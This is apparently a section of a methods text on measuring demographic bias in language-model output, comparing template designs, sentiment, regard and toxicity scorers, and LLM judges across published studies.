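With a fixed budget, a researcher has to choose between many templates with a few texts each and a few templates with many texts. Let T be the number of templates and n the number of texts per group from each. Suppose the true gap varies between templates with standard deviation s, and the scores of single texts from one template have standard deviation σ. The standard error of the average gap is then

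SE = √( s² / T + 2σ² / (n · T) ).

The second term depends only on n · T, the total number of texts per group, so it doesn't matter how the researcher divides them. The first term shrinks only with more templates. With s = 0.06 and σ = 0.3, as in the earlier examples, 3,000 texts per group give these results:

| Templates | Texts per group from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
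| 10 | 300 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.013 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.008 |

Under the same assumptions, the standard error is 0.019 for Huang and colleagues' ten templates with 1,000 texts each and 0.013 for Gopher's 34 templates with 100 each, even though the second design has about a third as many texts in total. The Gopher team tried both 100 and 800 texts per prompt before choosing 100. More texts made the team more certain about each prompt, but using more templates made the overall trends slightly less noisy.

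The formula treats the templates as a random sample of possible openings. Thirty rewordings of one sentence are closer to one template than to thirty, because their gaps tend to be similar. The police-dispatch audit used different scenarios and several wordings of each scenario, with three samples of each wording, so that the effects of wording would average out.

Small samples per template inflate the Wasserstein-1 distance, because chance can only push it up. Two groups with the same score distribution will appear about three times as far apart with 100 texts per group as with 1,000. Huang and colleagues' individual fairness score averages distances from single templates, so adding templates doesn't remove the error. Their group fairness score, which the Gopher team used, pools the texts first and is inflated much less. A difference in means isn't inflated this way.

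### Names and natural prompts

First names avoid part of the markedness problem. Writers use a name for almost anyone, so "Emily could" and "Lakisha could" are both ordinary openings, whereas "The White person could" is not. Names are also easy to swap in the crossed design. But they carry information about more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested what four language models associated with the names it used. All four identified the intended race every time. One model also associated 93% of the names typical of Black Americans with lower social status, while another associated none of them with it. Two models associated 70% and 100% of the Hispanic names, respectively, with people born abroad. A lower sentiment score for the Hispanic names could therefore reflect a bias against immigrants.

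A model that can identify a name when asked may still not use that information in other tasks. Tonneau and colleagues signalled users' race in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, a passage of earlier conversation, or a request in African American English. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 99% of cases when given the label, but in only 9% to 36% when given a typically Black first name, depending on the list of names. If a test with names finds no gap, this can therefore mean that the language model treats the groups alike, or that it didn't infer the group from the name. Vohra and Ravikiran's main result, that none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction, is less reassuring for this reason.

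Explicit labels often produce larger gaps. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly seven language models linked words of a Dutch street language with the names of people from migrant families. When the prompt also stated the names' ethnic background and the words' language, the bias score rose by 0.36 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The rise was greatest in the larger models.

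The choice of signal can even change the direction of a result. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one way of signalling race favoured Black users and another favoured white users, with error bars that didn't overlap. Using only one signal would have led to a different conclusion about race from the majority of signals in 32% of cases. The answers were "yes", "no" or a sum of money, so the study needed no sentiment scorer, and the disagreement must come from the language models or from other information in the signals.

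The natural signals (requests in dialect and earlier conversations) also changed how hard the text was to read, and reading difficulty predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, but its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than any other model's. It apparently responded to the language without associating it with a group.

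Natural prompts have another drawback in a sentiment test. If the opening is in dialect, the language model may continue in dialect, and a scorer trained mostly on standard English may misjudge the whole text. The researcher can replace a label or a name before scoring, but a dialect has no single word to replace, and translating the continuation into standard English would rewrite the content that the test is meant to measure. Labels and names are therefore better for separating model bias from scorer bias, preferably with both used in the same templates and a separate result reported for each.

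## Choosing the scorer: trained classifiers, word lists and regard

The controls so far change the text or the prompt, but a researcher can also rate the same texts with different scorers. If several scorers with different weaknesses all rate group A's texts lower than group B's, a quirk of one scorer is unlikely to explain the gap. The strength of this evidence depends on how different the scorers are and whether sentiment is the right thing to measure.

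### Three scorers on the same texts

Huang and colleagues scored their continuations in three ways. The first scorer was Google's sentiment service. The second was a classifier built on the pre-trained model BERT, which they fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews. It labelled 92.7% of the held-out sentences correctly. The third only counts opinion words. If a text contains p words from a list of positive words and n from a list of negative ones, its score is

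p / (p + n),

or 0.5 if it contains neither. A text with two positive words and one negative word scores 0.67.

The study includes a word count because the other two scorers might be biased. The word lists contain no identity terms, so changing "baker" to "accountant" can't change the score. However, the word count classified only 69.6% of the film-review sentences correctly. It treats "not good" as praise and gives a text with one positive word the same score as a text with ten.

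After training meant to reduce bias, the gaps shrank under all three scorers. The word count is the most informative of these, because the training also changed how often the texts named the occupation. In the model trained on Wikipedia, the share of continuations that named it fell from 24.3% to 2.0% under the heaviest penalty. A scorer affected by the word "accountant" would therefore show a smaller gap even if the rest of the text had stayed the same. The word count isn't affected by the occupation's name, so a fall in its gap must come from other words.

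The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare. Huang and colleagues point out that the three scorers use their scales differently, so the fairness scores differ too. Accuracy also matters. Suppose every text is either positive or negative, and a scorer labels each one correctly with probability q, whatever the group. Its errors then shrink the difference between the groups' shares of positive texts:

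measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap.

If the true gap is 0.10, a scorer that is right 92.7% of the time would measure 0.085, and one that is right 69.6% of the time would measure 0.039. Neither scorer is biased in this example, but a researcher who saw both figures might conclude that more than half of the first gap was scorer bias, because the word list didn't reproduce it.

Agreement between scorers is weaker evidence when they learned from the same data. In an unusual case of this problem, Huang and colleagues trained their language model to reduce bias using a small classifier that had learned from sentences labelled by Google's service. This indirectly trained the model to do well on Google's scores. A smaller gap on those scores was therefore weak evidence, and they relied mainly on the other two scorers.

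The same thing happens less visibly when two classifiers share a pre-trained model or a set of labelled reviews. Suppose the biases of different scorers for a given pair of groups have standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. Averaging k scorers leaves a bias with standard deviation

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ) / k ).

If each scorer's error has standard deviation σ, averaging three scorers with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.58σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three scorers reduces it only to 0.82σ, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.71σ. Adding one word list to a trained classifier therefore probably helps more than adding four classifiers trained on the same film reviews.

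### What word lists measure

Other word lists may contain identity terms, because some of these terms also have emotional meanings. For example, "black" can mean gloomy, so a dictionary that rates words out of context may give it a negative value.

Word-list scores also depend on topic. "The nurse treats patients in pain" describes a job neutrally, but any reasonable list counts "pain" as negative. If one occupation involves more illness or crime than another, a word count will score it lower even when the language model describes both with equal respect.

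OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used a word list to test for racial bias. The team filled three templates, such as "People would describe the [race] person as", with different races and generated 800 texts from each filled template. They then looked up the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of word sentiment. On their scale, "wonderfulness" scores 100, "horrid" −87.5 and "chalet" 0. Across seven models of different sizes, "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three and "Black" the lowest in five. The differences were slightly smaller in the larger models.

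These values describe each group's distinctive vocabulary, not the average tone of its texts. If two sets of texts share nearly all their words, the few that differ can still have very different values.

The team cautioned that the prompts explicitly mentioned race, so the models wrote about race more than they otherwise would. They also noted that a text about slavery will contain many negative words, which can give a group a low score for historical reasons. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar test with the same dictionary, averaged over all the generated words. Negative words were again more common in the texts about Black people, while the results for Asian and white people were similar. The paper includes neither caveat and calls the bias severe.

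*The Pile* (2021), which describes a large collection of training text, supports the more cautious reading. Its compilers examined the words people had written near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The average sentiment was negative for every racial group, and lowest for "black", at −0.15. They suspect that one reason is news reports, which often describe a suspect as, for example, "an asian man". The four words most characteristic of "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". "Unarmed" probably comes largely from reports of police shootings in which the Black man is the victim, and a word list cannot distinguish such a report from an insult.

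### When the scorers disagree

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* compared tools directly. The researchers divided the mean score of texts about women by the mean score of texts about men, so a sentiment ratio above 1 favours women. For GPT-2, with openings taken from Wikipedia sentences in the BOLD benchmark, VADER gave a ratio of 1.03 and a tool based on DistilBERT gave 0.94. For GPT-3 they also used HONEST, a set of simple templates such as "The woman is the most". These are the ratios for GPT-3's ten-token continuations:

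| Scorer | BOLD | HONEST |
|---|---|---|
| VADER (sentiment) | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| DistilBERT (sentiment) | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard classifier | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Detoxify (toxicity) | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.85 | 1.30 |

On BOLD, VADER's ratio favours women and DistilBERT's slightly favours men. On HONEST, it is the other way round.

The paper describes its DistilBERT tool as a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on SQuAD, but SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages and has no sentiment labels. The footnote links to a model trained to find the answers to such questions. Loading that model as a sentiment classifier would normally add a new output layer with random weights, so its scores would have nothing to do with sentiment.

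The team may have used a real sentiment classifier and linked to the wrong one. A random output layer tends to give nearly every text a similar score, so the ratios should all be close to 1. The 0.98 on BOLD fits this, but the 1.39 on HONEST does not. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is weak evidence of how far two working sentiment scorers disagree.

The ratios also exaggerate some differences. VADER's scores run from −1 to 1, so a group's mean can be close to zero. If the means were 0.10 for women and 0.08 for men, the ratio would be 1.25, although the groups differ by only 0.02. A tool that scores from 0 to 1 might give means of 0.49 and 0.50, a similarly small gap, but the ratio would be 0.98.

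The results from the two toxicity tools don't depend on the doubtful footnote, and they disagree more. On BOLD, Detoxify rated the texts about women 1.83 times as toxic as those about men, while Jigsaw's Perspective rated them less toxic than those about men. Here too, small means make the ratio unstable. If 1,000 texts have a mean toxicity of 0.02, replacing ten harmless texts with extremely toxic ones would raise the mean to about 0.03 and increase the ratio by half. Differences in means with error bars, as in the crossed design, would show whether the tools contradict each other.

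A disagreement may also mean that one scorer doesn't work on the texts being scored. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) used a main automatic judge, a second judge as a check, and a rule-based measure. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.45. On two existing sets of labelled Chinese comments, the second judge had found just 0.4% and 2.8% of the offensive ones. The researchers decided that it couldn't validate the first. A scorer that misses almost all offensive comments will find almost no gap between groups, so the second judge's agreement that two groups were treated alike would have meant nothing. Each scorer therefore needs a test on labelled text like the text it will score before its results can count for or against another's.

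### Regard instead of sentiment

Even a perfect sentiment scorer may measure the wrong thing. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* introduced regard for this reason. A text's overall tone can differ from how favourably it presents the group, as four of the paper's example sentences show:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | positive | negative |
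| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | negative | positive |
| "XYZ was very bright and was always helpful." | positive | positive |
| "XYZ was a major bully." | negative | negative |

In the first sentence, the happiness belongs to the friend. In the second, a sad event happens to someone the text presents as kind.

The instructions to annotators tie regard to the person's characteristics. Being fired lowers regard but being laid off does not, because people are usually fired for something they did or failed to do. The instructions also ask what most people would think, so regard includes social status. A doctor counts as positive and a waitress as neutral. This helps detect whether a language model gives one group the more respected jobs, but it also builds common prejudices about jobs into the measure.

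The annotators rated both sentiment and regard. For templates about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", the two ratings had a correlation of 0.95, so sentiment was a good substitute for regard. For templates about occupations, such as "XYZ worked as", the correlation was only 0.70. Sentences about respect tend to contain adjectives that indicate both sentiment and regard, whereas a sentence about a job may raise or lower someone's standing without any emotional words. Researchers who use occupation templates therefore have more reason to measure regard.

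Measuring regard automatically requires a classifier, and the original one was trained on very little data. The team started with 360 generated sentences and kept the 302 that most annotators had labelled positive, neutral or negative. They used 212 for training, 60 for tuning and 30 for the final test. The BERT-based version classified just under 80% of the test sentences correctly, more than 20 percentage points better than the alternatives. With only 30 test sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%.

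The team's choice of sentences may also matter. To get a varied sample, they took three sentences that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative for each filled template. The training data therefore probably included few sentences that lower someone's standing but get a neutral sentiment score, which are the ones where regard is most useful. The audit of a later version with the word "Atheists" suggested that the classifier has scorer bias too.

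*BOLD* shows how much the choice between sentiment and regard can matter. It took texts from Wikipedia, GPT-2, BERT and three settings of the CTRL model, replaced people's names with "Person", and scored the same texts with VADER, the regard classifier and lists of emotion words. Over all six sources, VADER rated 4.7% of the texts about women negative and 6.9% of those about men. The regard classifier also rated a smaller share of the texts about women negative in five of the six sources, but in GPT-2's texts it rated 33.0% of those about women negative and 27.9% of those about men. By the emotion lists, however, GPT-2's texts about men contained slightly more anger, fear and sadness than those about women.

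A bias against "she" in the regard classifier probably doesn't explain this result, since it should have affected the other five sources similarly. GPT-2 may have written about women in ways that lower their standing without using many negative words. The results for positive regard are more ambiguous, because the classifier found more positive texts about men than about women in all six sources, including Wikipedia. Either all six present men more favourably, or the classifier reacts to male pronouns. Changing the pronouns and rescoring the texts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

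### Low scores that are accurate

"The Muslim woman was attacked on her way home" should get a low sentiment score, and so should the same sentence about a Christian woman. If a language model writes such sentences more often about Muslims, the sentiment scores will show a gap even if the scorer is unbiased. The crossed design will correctly attribute this gap to the language model, but the sentences don't insult anyone. Regard handles this case better, because its annotators were told that being murdered by a neighbour doesn't change how people regard the victim.

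Toxicity scores have the same problem. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Detoxify gave 0.98 out of 1 to a GPT-2 text in which a man rapes a bride. A high score is understandable because the text is disturbing, but it would be wrong to count the text as an attack on brides.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports such a gap between countries in DeepMind's test of Gopher. The mean scores formed two clusters, with all the Middle Eastern countries in the lower one. When the team compared the verbs in the texts, "flee", "escape" and "leave" were more common for Syria than for Iceland, while "visit", "see" and "eat" were more common for Iceland. Millions of people had fled Syria's civil war, so a text about fleeing Syria is accurate and a low score for it is correct.

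This explanation fits Iran less well, so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for the whole lower cluster. Iran's most distinctive verbs, compared with Iceland's, included "travel", "get", "help" and "show". Its low scores could come from other words, such as those about sanctions, or from a scorer that reacts to "Iran" or "Tehran", both of which appeared often.

People disagree about whether a gap like Syria's is model bias. The Gopher team warned that enforcing equal sentiment across countries "might erase historical and political context". On this view, training a model to write as cheerfully about wartime Syria as about Iceland would make it worse, because it would mislead readers. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, define a model as unfair if the scores differ by more than the chosen tolerance, whatever the reason. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify what a fair model should do, and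 suggest that laws or regulators might define it.

There is also a substantive argument for calling the gap a bias. Syrians cook, study and play music, and a model that brings up the war whenever someone mentions a Syrian reduces them to one topic, even if every sentence is true. The strength of this argument depends on the template. A continuation of "The history of Syria is characterized by" can hardly leave out war, but "A musician from Syria is coming next week, and" gives no reason to mention it. Gopher's test included both openings, and averaging them mixes a question about a country with a question about a person. Reporting the two kinds of template separately would leave much less to dispute.

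Another approach is to compare the generated text with what people have written. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) applied the same sentiment classifier to the models' continuations and to the Wikipedia sentences from which BOLD's openings came. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, subtracted one score from the other:

relative negative regard = negative regard of the model's text − negative regard of the Wikipedia text.

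If the subject itself is grim, both texts should score badly, and the subtraction removes that part. It also removes any reaction of the classifier that is the same for both texts. Applying the formula to the regard figures in *BOLD* gives these results for GPT-2:

| Texts about | GPT-2, negative regard | Wikipedia, negative regard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 30.6% | 13.8% | 16.8 points |
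| European Americans | 30.3% | 12.5% | 17.8 points |
| Women | 33.0% | 5.8% | 27.2 points |
| Men | 27.9% | 7.4% | 20.5 points |

The gap between women and men grows from 5.1 to 6.7 points. The gap between African and European Americans reverses, from 0.3 points against African Americans to 1.0 point against European Americans. Both racial gaps are so small that they may be noise, but the example shows that the baseline can determine which group appears worse off.

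Subtracting the Wikipedia baseline is fair only if Wikipedia is itself unbiased. If its articles contain more about crime when the subject is Black, a model that copies this pattern gets a score of zero. Template tests also usually have no matching human-written text to use as a baseline.

A less negative text can also be less informative. Haq and Saldías told two models the user's race or nationality, or signalled it by writing the request in dialect. When the prompt stated that the user was Black or Singaporean, the answers about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former American congressman, were mostly vague, with phrases such as "legal trouble". When the request was in dialect, the answers mentioned his conviction or his time in prison. The vaguer answers would presumably score better on regard, although they leave out the main fact.

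### Scorers in recent benchmarks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely heavily on VADER, which dates from 2014, and on regard classifiers that go back to the 2019 work. *AccessEval* (2025) tests for disability bias, *Debias It Yourself* (2026) tries to teach language models to correct their own biases, and *MASCRDM* (2026) looks for compliance risks during training. Together with the studies already described, they used these scorers:

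| Study | Texts | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* | BOLD continuations, race and gender | DistilBERT sentiment classifier |
| *AccessEval* | Responses to prompts about disability | VADER, regard classifier, language model |
| Tenorio and colleagues | Continuations, several groups | VADER, Detoxify, regard classifier |
| Haq and Saldías | BOLD continuations | Regard classifier, minus the Wikipedia score |
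| *Debias It Yourself* | Continuations of respect and occupation templates | Regard classifier |
| *Debias It Yourself* | HONEST continuations | GPT-5.5 |
| *MASCRDM* | BOLD continuations | Sentiment score, emotion measures |

Some of these studies use regard only for the groups it was designed for. Tenorio and colleagues, for example, measured it only for gender and race. *AccessEval* applied it to text about disability, which wasn't among the groups in the original training sentences, so its regard scores need a separate check.

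The way a study summarises its scores can matter as much as the scorer. *MASCRDM* treats sentiment closer to zero as less biased and compares methods by their distance from zero. If texts about one group average +0.1 and texts about another average −0.1, both are equally far from zero, so this measure does not show the gap of 0.2 between them. A model whose texts average +0.3 for every group would look more biased, although it treats the groups alike.

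In *Debias It Yourself*, one version of the method cut the share of texts with negative regard from 10.7% to 5.6% and raised the share with positive regard from 45.5% to 73.5%. These figures are averages over six groups (Black and white people, women and men, gay and straight people). They show that the language model wrote more favourably about these groups on average, but not whether the gap between any two of them changed.

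Several scorers can check one another only if they measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues used three sentiment scorers, so a disagreement pointed to an error in at least one of them. *AccessEval* combines VADER, which scores sentiment, and the regard classifier with a language model that rates qualities such as relevance, completeness and accuracy. An answer about a wheelchair user can be gloomy, respectful and incomplete at once, so the three scores may all be right even when they differ, and agreement between them doesn't confirm any of them. To check VADER's result, *AccessEval* would need a second sentiment scorer.

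## Language models as scorers

A language model can also rate texts, and researchers often call a model used this way a judge. It needs only a prompt that contains the text and asks for a score, without training on labelled texts. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, told models to act as a financial analyst, rate a passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), and output only the score. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, asked for a number from 1 to 100 for the strength of the emotion in sentences such as "Alonzo feels miserable".

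The prompt can also specify whom the rating is about. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, gave models a sentence and a name and asked whether the sentence was negative, neutral or positive towards that person. This is closer to regard than to overall tone. A good judge can also handle negation and track who did what to whom, which a word list can't.

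Judges still make mistakes, and the prompt affects how many. Before their main experiment, Elbouanani and colleagues tested prompts with zero, six and nine worked examples on 450 sentences from political news. With nine, Llama 3 70B reached an F1 score of 0.73 in English. In Arabic, the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.38 with no examples, 0.24 with six and 0.53 with nine. Current models probably do better, but a judge and its prompt need testing on labelled text, as a classifier does. Feng and colleagues' comparison with VADER suggests that replacing a word list with a judge can also change a study's result, and without human ratings nobody can tell which scorer was right.

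A one-word answer hides small differences. If the software reveals the probability of each possible answer, the researcher can calculate a finer score:

score = sum over the labels of (value of the label × its probability).

Suppose "positive" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "negative" as −1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5. If changing the identity term changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score falls to 0.3, although "positive" is still the most likely answer.

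Unlike a classifier, a judge may also fail to return a score. In Nakagawa and colleagues' study, Qwen2-7B produced usable pairs of scores for fewer than 1,900 passages, while each of the other six models did so for about 10,000. If a judge refuses to rate texts about one group more often than texts about another, the remaining texts are not a fair sample, so researchers should report the share of missing scores for each group.

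### When one model writes and rates

Letting the language model under test score its own texts is convenient, but its associations then affect the result twice. This may exaggerate the gap if the model writes less favourably about group B and also scores texts lower when they name B. Elbouanani and colleagues warn that earlier research may have compounded biases in this way by having language models rate descriptions that language models had written.

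Shared associations can also make a real gap vanish. Suppose the judge partly rates a text by comparison with what it expects for that group. Write t for the score a fair reader would give, e for the average score the judge expects for the group the text names, ē for the average of its expectations for the two groups, and λ for the weight of these expectations, from 0 to 1. The judge's score is then

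f = t − λ(e − ē).

Suppose the fair scores average 0.60 for texts about A and 0.50 for texts about B. If the model that wrote the texts also judges them, and its expected averages are exactly these, the measured gap is (1 − λ) × 0.10, which is half the true gap at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1. With a different judge whose expected gap is only 0.04, the measured gap would be at least 0.06.

The crossed design exposes this kind of cancellation. With λ = 1, the four means are:

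| | Terms for A | Terms for B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts generated for A | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Texts generated for B | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The original texts both average 0.55. But the model part is +0.10 and the scorer part −0.10, so the split recovers the true gap.

Swapping the group names can't recover a gap that comes from a blind spot shared by the model that writes the texts and the model that scores them. Suppose 30% of the texts about B, and none of those about A, contain a condescending remark for which a fair reader would take off 0.2. The true gap is 0.06. A model that writes such remarks may also take nothing off for them when it scores the texts, whichever group is named. All four means then come out equal. Detecting the gap requires human readers or a judge without the same blind spot.

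Language models used as judges can overlook biased content. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models whether scenarios from four datasets were biased. According to the datasets, all of them were, but DeepSeek-R1 missed 3% and Llama 3.1 8B missed 33%. In one dataset, the models on average missed more bias when the stereotype concerned a historically advantaged group, such as men. A judge with this tendency would undercount biased texts about men compared with those about women.

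The models also gave higher scores to explanations they had written themselves, which is consistent with a general preference for their own writing. Such a preference would raise both groups' scores equally, though, so it would not change the gap between them.

The low miss rates are hard to interpret because the test contained no unbiased scenarios, so a model that called everything biased would have a perfect score. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, missed only 4.2%, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o, and this may well be because it tends to answer "biased".

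### Changing only the name

A judge's reaction to an identity term is easiest to see in a sentence the judge did not write. In their main experiment, Elbouanani and colleagues put the names of 1,319 politicians into the 450 sentences, a third of them positive, a third neutral and a third negative. Seven language models rated the completed sentences in six languages, producing nearly 25 million ratings. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how mixed they are. It is zero if every name gets the same rating, and one bit if half the names get one rating and half get another.

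The average entropy was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. Names from the left and centre got more positive ratings than names from the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and they were also larger in bigger models. Individuals' average ratings ranged from −0.81 for Adolf Hitler to +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought the Mafia. Marine Le Pen averaged −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23.

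Two features of the experiment may have inflated these differences. First, one of the nine worked examples in the prompt labels a fairly neutral sentence about voters who had backed Le Pen as "negative", which could teach a model to give lower ratings to sentences with far-right names. Second, the team removed many sentences that would make no sense with another name, but kept one in which someone recommends that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties". With Joe Biden in Mussolini's place, the sentence means something very different, so a careful human might also rate it differently.

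The worked example can't fully explain the political pattern, because a later audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found the same pattern with and without examples in the prompt. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion ratings from 16 models whose weights are public. The ratings covered sentiment and nine more specific questions, such as whether a company had broken regulations, for 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each meant to have the same answer whichever name it contained. For example, a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification" isn't credible, whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

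The average bias scores were +0.62 for Sweden, +0.60 for Denmark, −0.91 for Syria and −1.26 for North Korea. Huang and colleagues' test included Denmark and Syria, so using a language model as the scorer would probably have widened the gap between those two countries.

The audit is strong evidence of the direction of these biases but weak evidence of their size, because it reports standardised scores. For each sentence, it subtracts the average over all names and divides by the standard deviation between names. Denmark and Syria are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. That is a gap of 0.03 on the original scale if the standard deviation between countries is 0.02, but only 0.003 if it is 0.002.

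The direction of a judge's bias can also depend on the question. Israel averaged +0.149 on three of the tasks and −0.427 when the judge had to detect breaches of international law. An audit of a judge should therefore use the exact prompt used in the template test.

Choosing a more capable judge may not help. In the 2026 audit, the average size of the bias scores was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. The paper also reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the overall size of the bias from 0.432 to 0.346. But it gives the same two numbers for how much bias varied between languages, so one of the two results is probably a copying error.

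### Leaving the name out

Nakagawa and colleagues compared each text with a version of the prompt that named no one. They took passages on financial performance from Japanese companies' earnings reports and had seven models score each passage twice, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The published counts yield these results for the six models that nearly always answered:

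| Judge | Passages whose score changed | Mean change when the name was added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | +0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | +0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | +0.03 |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed its score most often, but its increases and decreases almost cancelled out. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest mean change, about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even that wouldn't create a gap between two groups of companies unless the name affected each group differently.

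Some of the changes may be due to chance rather than the company, because a judge can give the same text a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. The paper reports no repeated runs of the same prompt. Scoring every passage twice without the name would show how many changes to expect from chance.

### Length, tone and other cues

Much of the research on biased judges concerns length, style or the order of answers. Order matters when a judge compares two answers, so scoring each text in a separate prompt avoids the problem. Length and style affect a template test only if they differ between groups.

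Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured several cues on the same scale. They had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, then changed the presentation of each answer while keeping its content. These are the average changes for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, when the cue was meant to lower the score:

| Cue | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Tone | −0.07 |
| Length | −0.60 |
| Social identity of the answer's author | −0.94 |
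| Poor ratings from earlier reviewers | −1.56 |

Identity had a larger effect than length or tone, but this is weak evidence about ordinary identity terms. The label described the author of the answer rather than a person in the text, and one example was "provided by an extremist", which gives a reader reason to distrust the answer. Labels for well-regarded groups also lowered the score, by about 0.2 on average. Mentioning any identity may have lowered the score, but testing that would require a version without a label.

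*BiasScope* looks for unknown biases automatically. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe a search in four steps:

1. A "teacher" model takes pairs of answers and rewrites the worse one to include a feature that may mislead the judge, such as extra length.
2. The judge chooses between the two answers and explains its choice.
3. The teacher reads the explanations of the wrong choices and proposes new biases.
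4. The teacher adds each proposed feature to the worse answers in a second dataset. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list and the search continues.

The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges, and these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Both numbers are probably too high. The researchers counted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, so some will have qualified by chance, and they measured the average increase on the same data they had used to select the biases.

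The two main examples in the paper are a preference for novelty and a preference for answers that exactly match a source. Length also seems to play a large part. On another dataset, the rewriting raised one Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but after the team cut the rewritten answers to about their original length, it was 27.9%. (Cutting may also have removed some of the misleading content.)

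Newer language-model judges don't necessarily reward length. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that padding answers lowered the average score GPT-4o gave them from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10.

Suppose a judge scores padded texts 0.04 lower, and the language model under test pads 25% of its texts about A and 50% of those about B. The judge then adds 0.01 to the gap. In the crossed design, this would count as the language model's bias, because swapping the identity term leaves the padding in place. Comparing only texts of similar length is a simple check.

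### Hiding the group from the judge

The most direct remedy is neutral substitution, and a test with politicians' names suggests it helps. Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matching the politician's gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, the judges' answers became more consistent and slightly more accurate, and most of the political differences disappeared.

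Some bias remained because the new names still revealed gender and origin. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. The judges may also have associated some invented names with real politicians. The two lowest-scoring names were Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi, whose surname resembles that of former French president Nicolas Sarkozy. "The person" is therefore a safer replacement than another name when testing for gender or nationality bias.

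A capable judge may still infer the group from the rest of the text. The researcher can check by asking it to guess the group in each neutral copy. If it guesses no better than chance, little information about the group is left. If it often guesses correctly, its ratings may or may not depend on the group it inferred.

### Telling the judge to ignore the group

An instruction such as "ignore the person's religion" is easy to add, but changes to the prompt have done little to remove other biases. Xu and colleagues asked their judges to score strictly or normally, with or without written reasoning. Strict scoring lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, but unfavourable cues reduced scores under all four prompts. Gao and colleagues found that the relative penalties were about the same with a detailed list of criteria as with a one-line request. In the 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues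 varied the number of examples and the form of the labels, but the direction of the biases never changed.

None of these prompts told the judge to disregard a group, so their results are only indirect evidence. Such an instruction could backfire by drawing attention to the group or making the judge overcompensate. The researcher can test the instruction by scoring the same counterfactual pairs with and without it. It works if the identity term's effect moves towards zero and the judge's accuracy on labelled texts doesn't fall.

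### Using judges from different developers

Using a judge from another developer at least avoids having a model score its own output. Averaging the scores of several judges is a less reliable safeguard, because the judges are often biased in the same direction. The 16 models in the 2026 audit had broadly similar biases about politicians and countries, although they came from American, Chinese, Canadian and French developers.

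Knowing who developed two models is also not enough to tell whether their biases are similar. In the earnings-report study, the companies whose scores GPT-4o raised when it saw their names had better recent stock returns than those whose scores it lowered. For GPT-3.5-turbo, also from OpenAI, the companies with raised scores had worse recent returns than those with lowered scores.

Liu and Chu found that models from the same family tended to agree, but agreement rates alone don't show how similar two judges are. Two judges that each call 97% of scenarios biased will agree on about 94% even if their errors are unrelated. Comparing how much each judge's score changes when the identity term changes is more informative. If the changes are similar, a second judge adds little.

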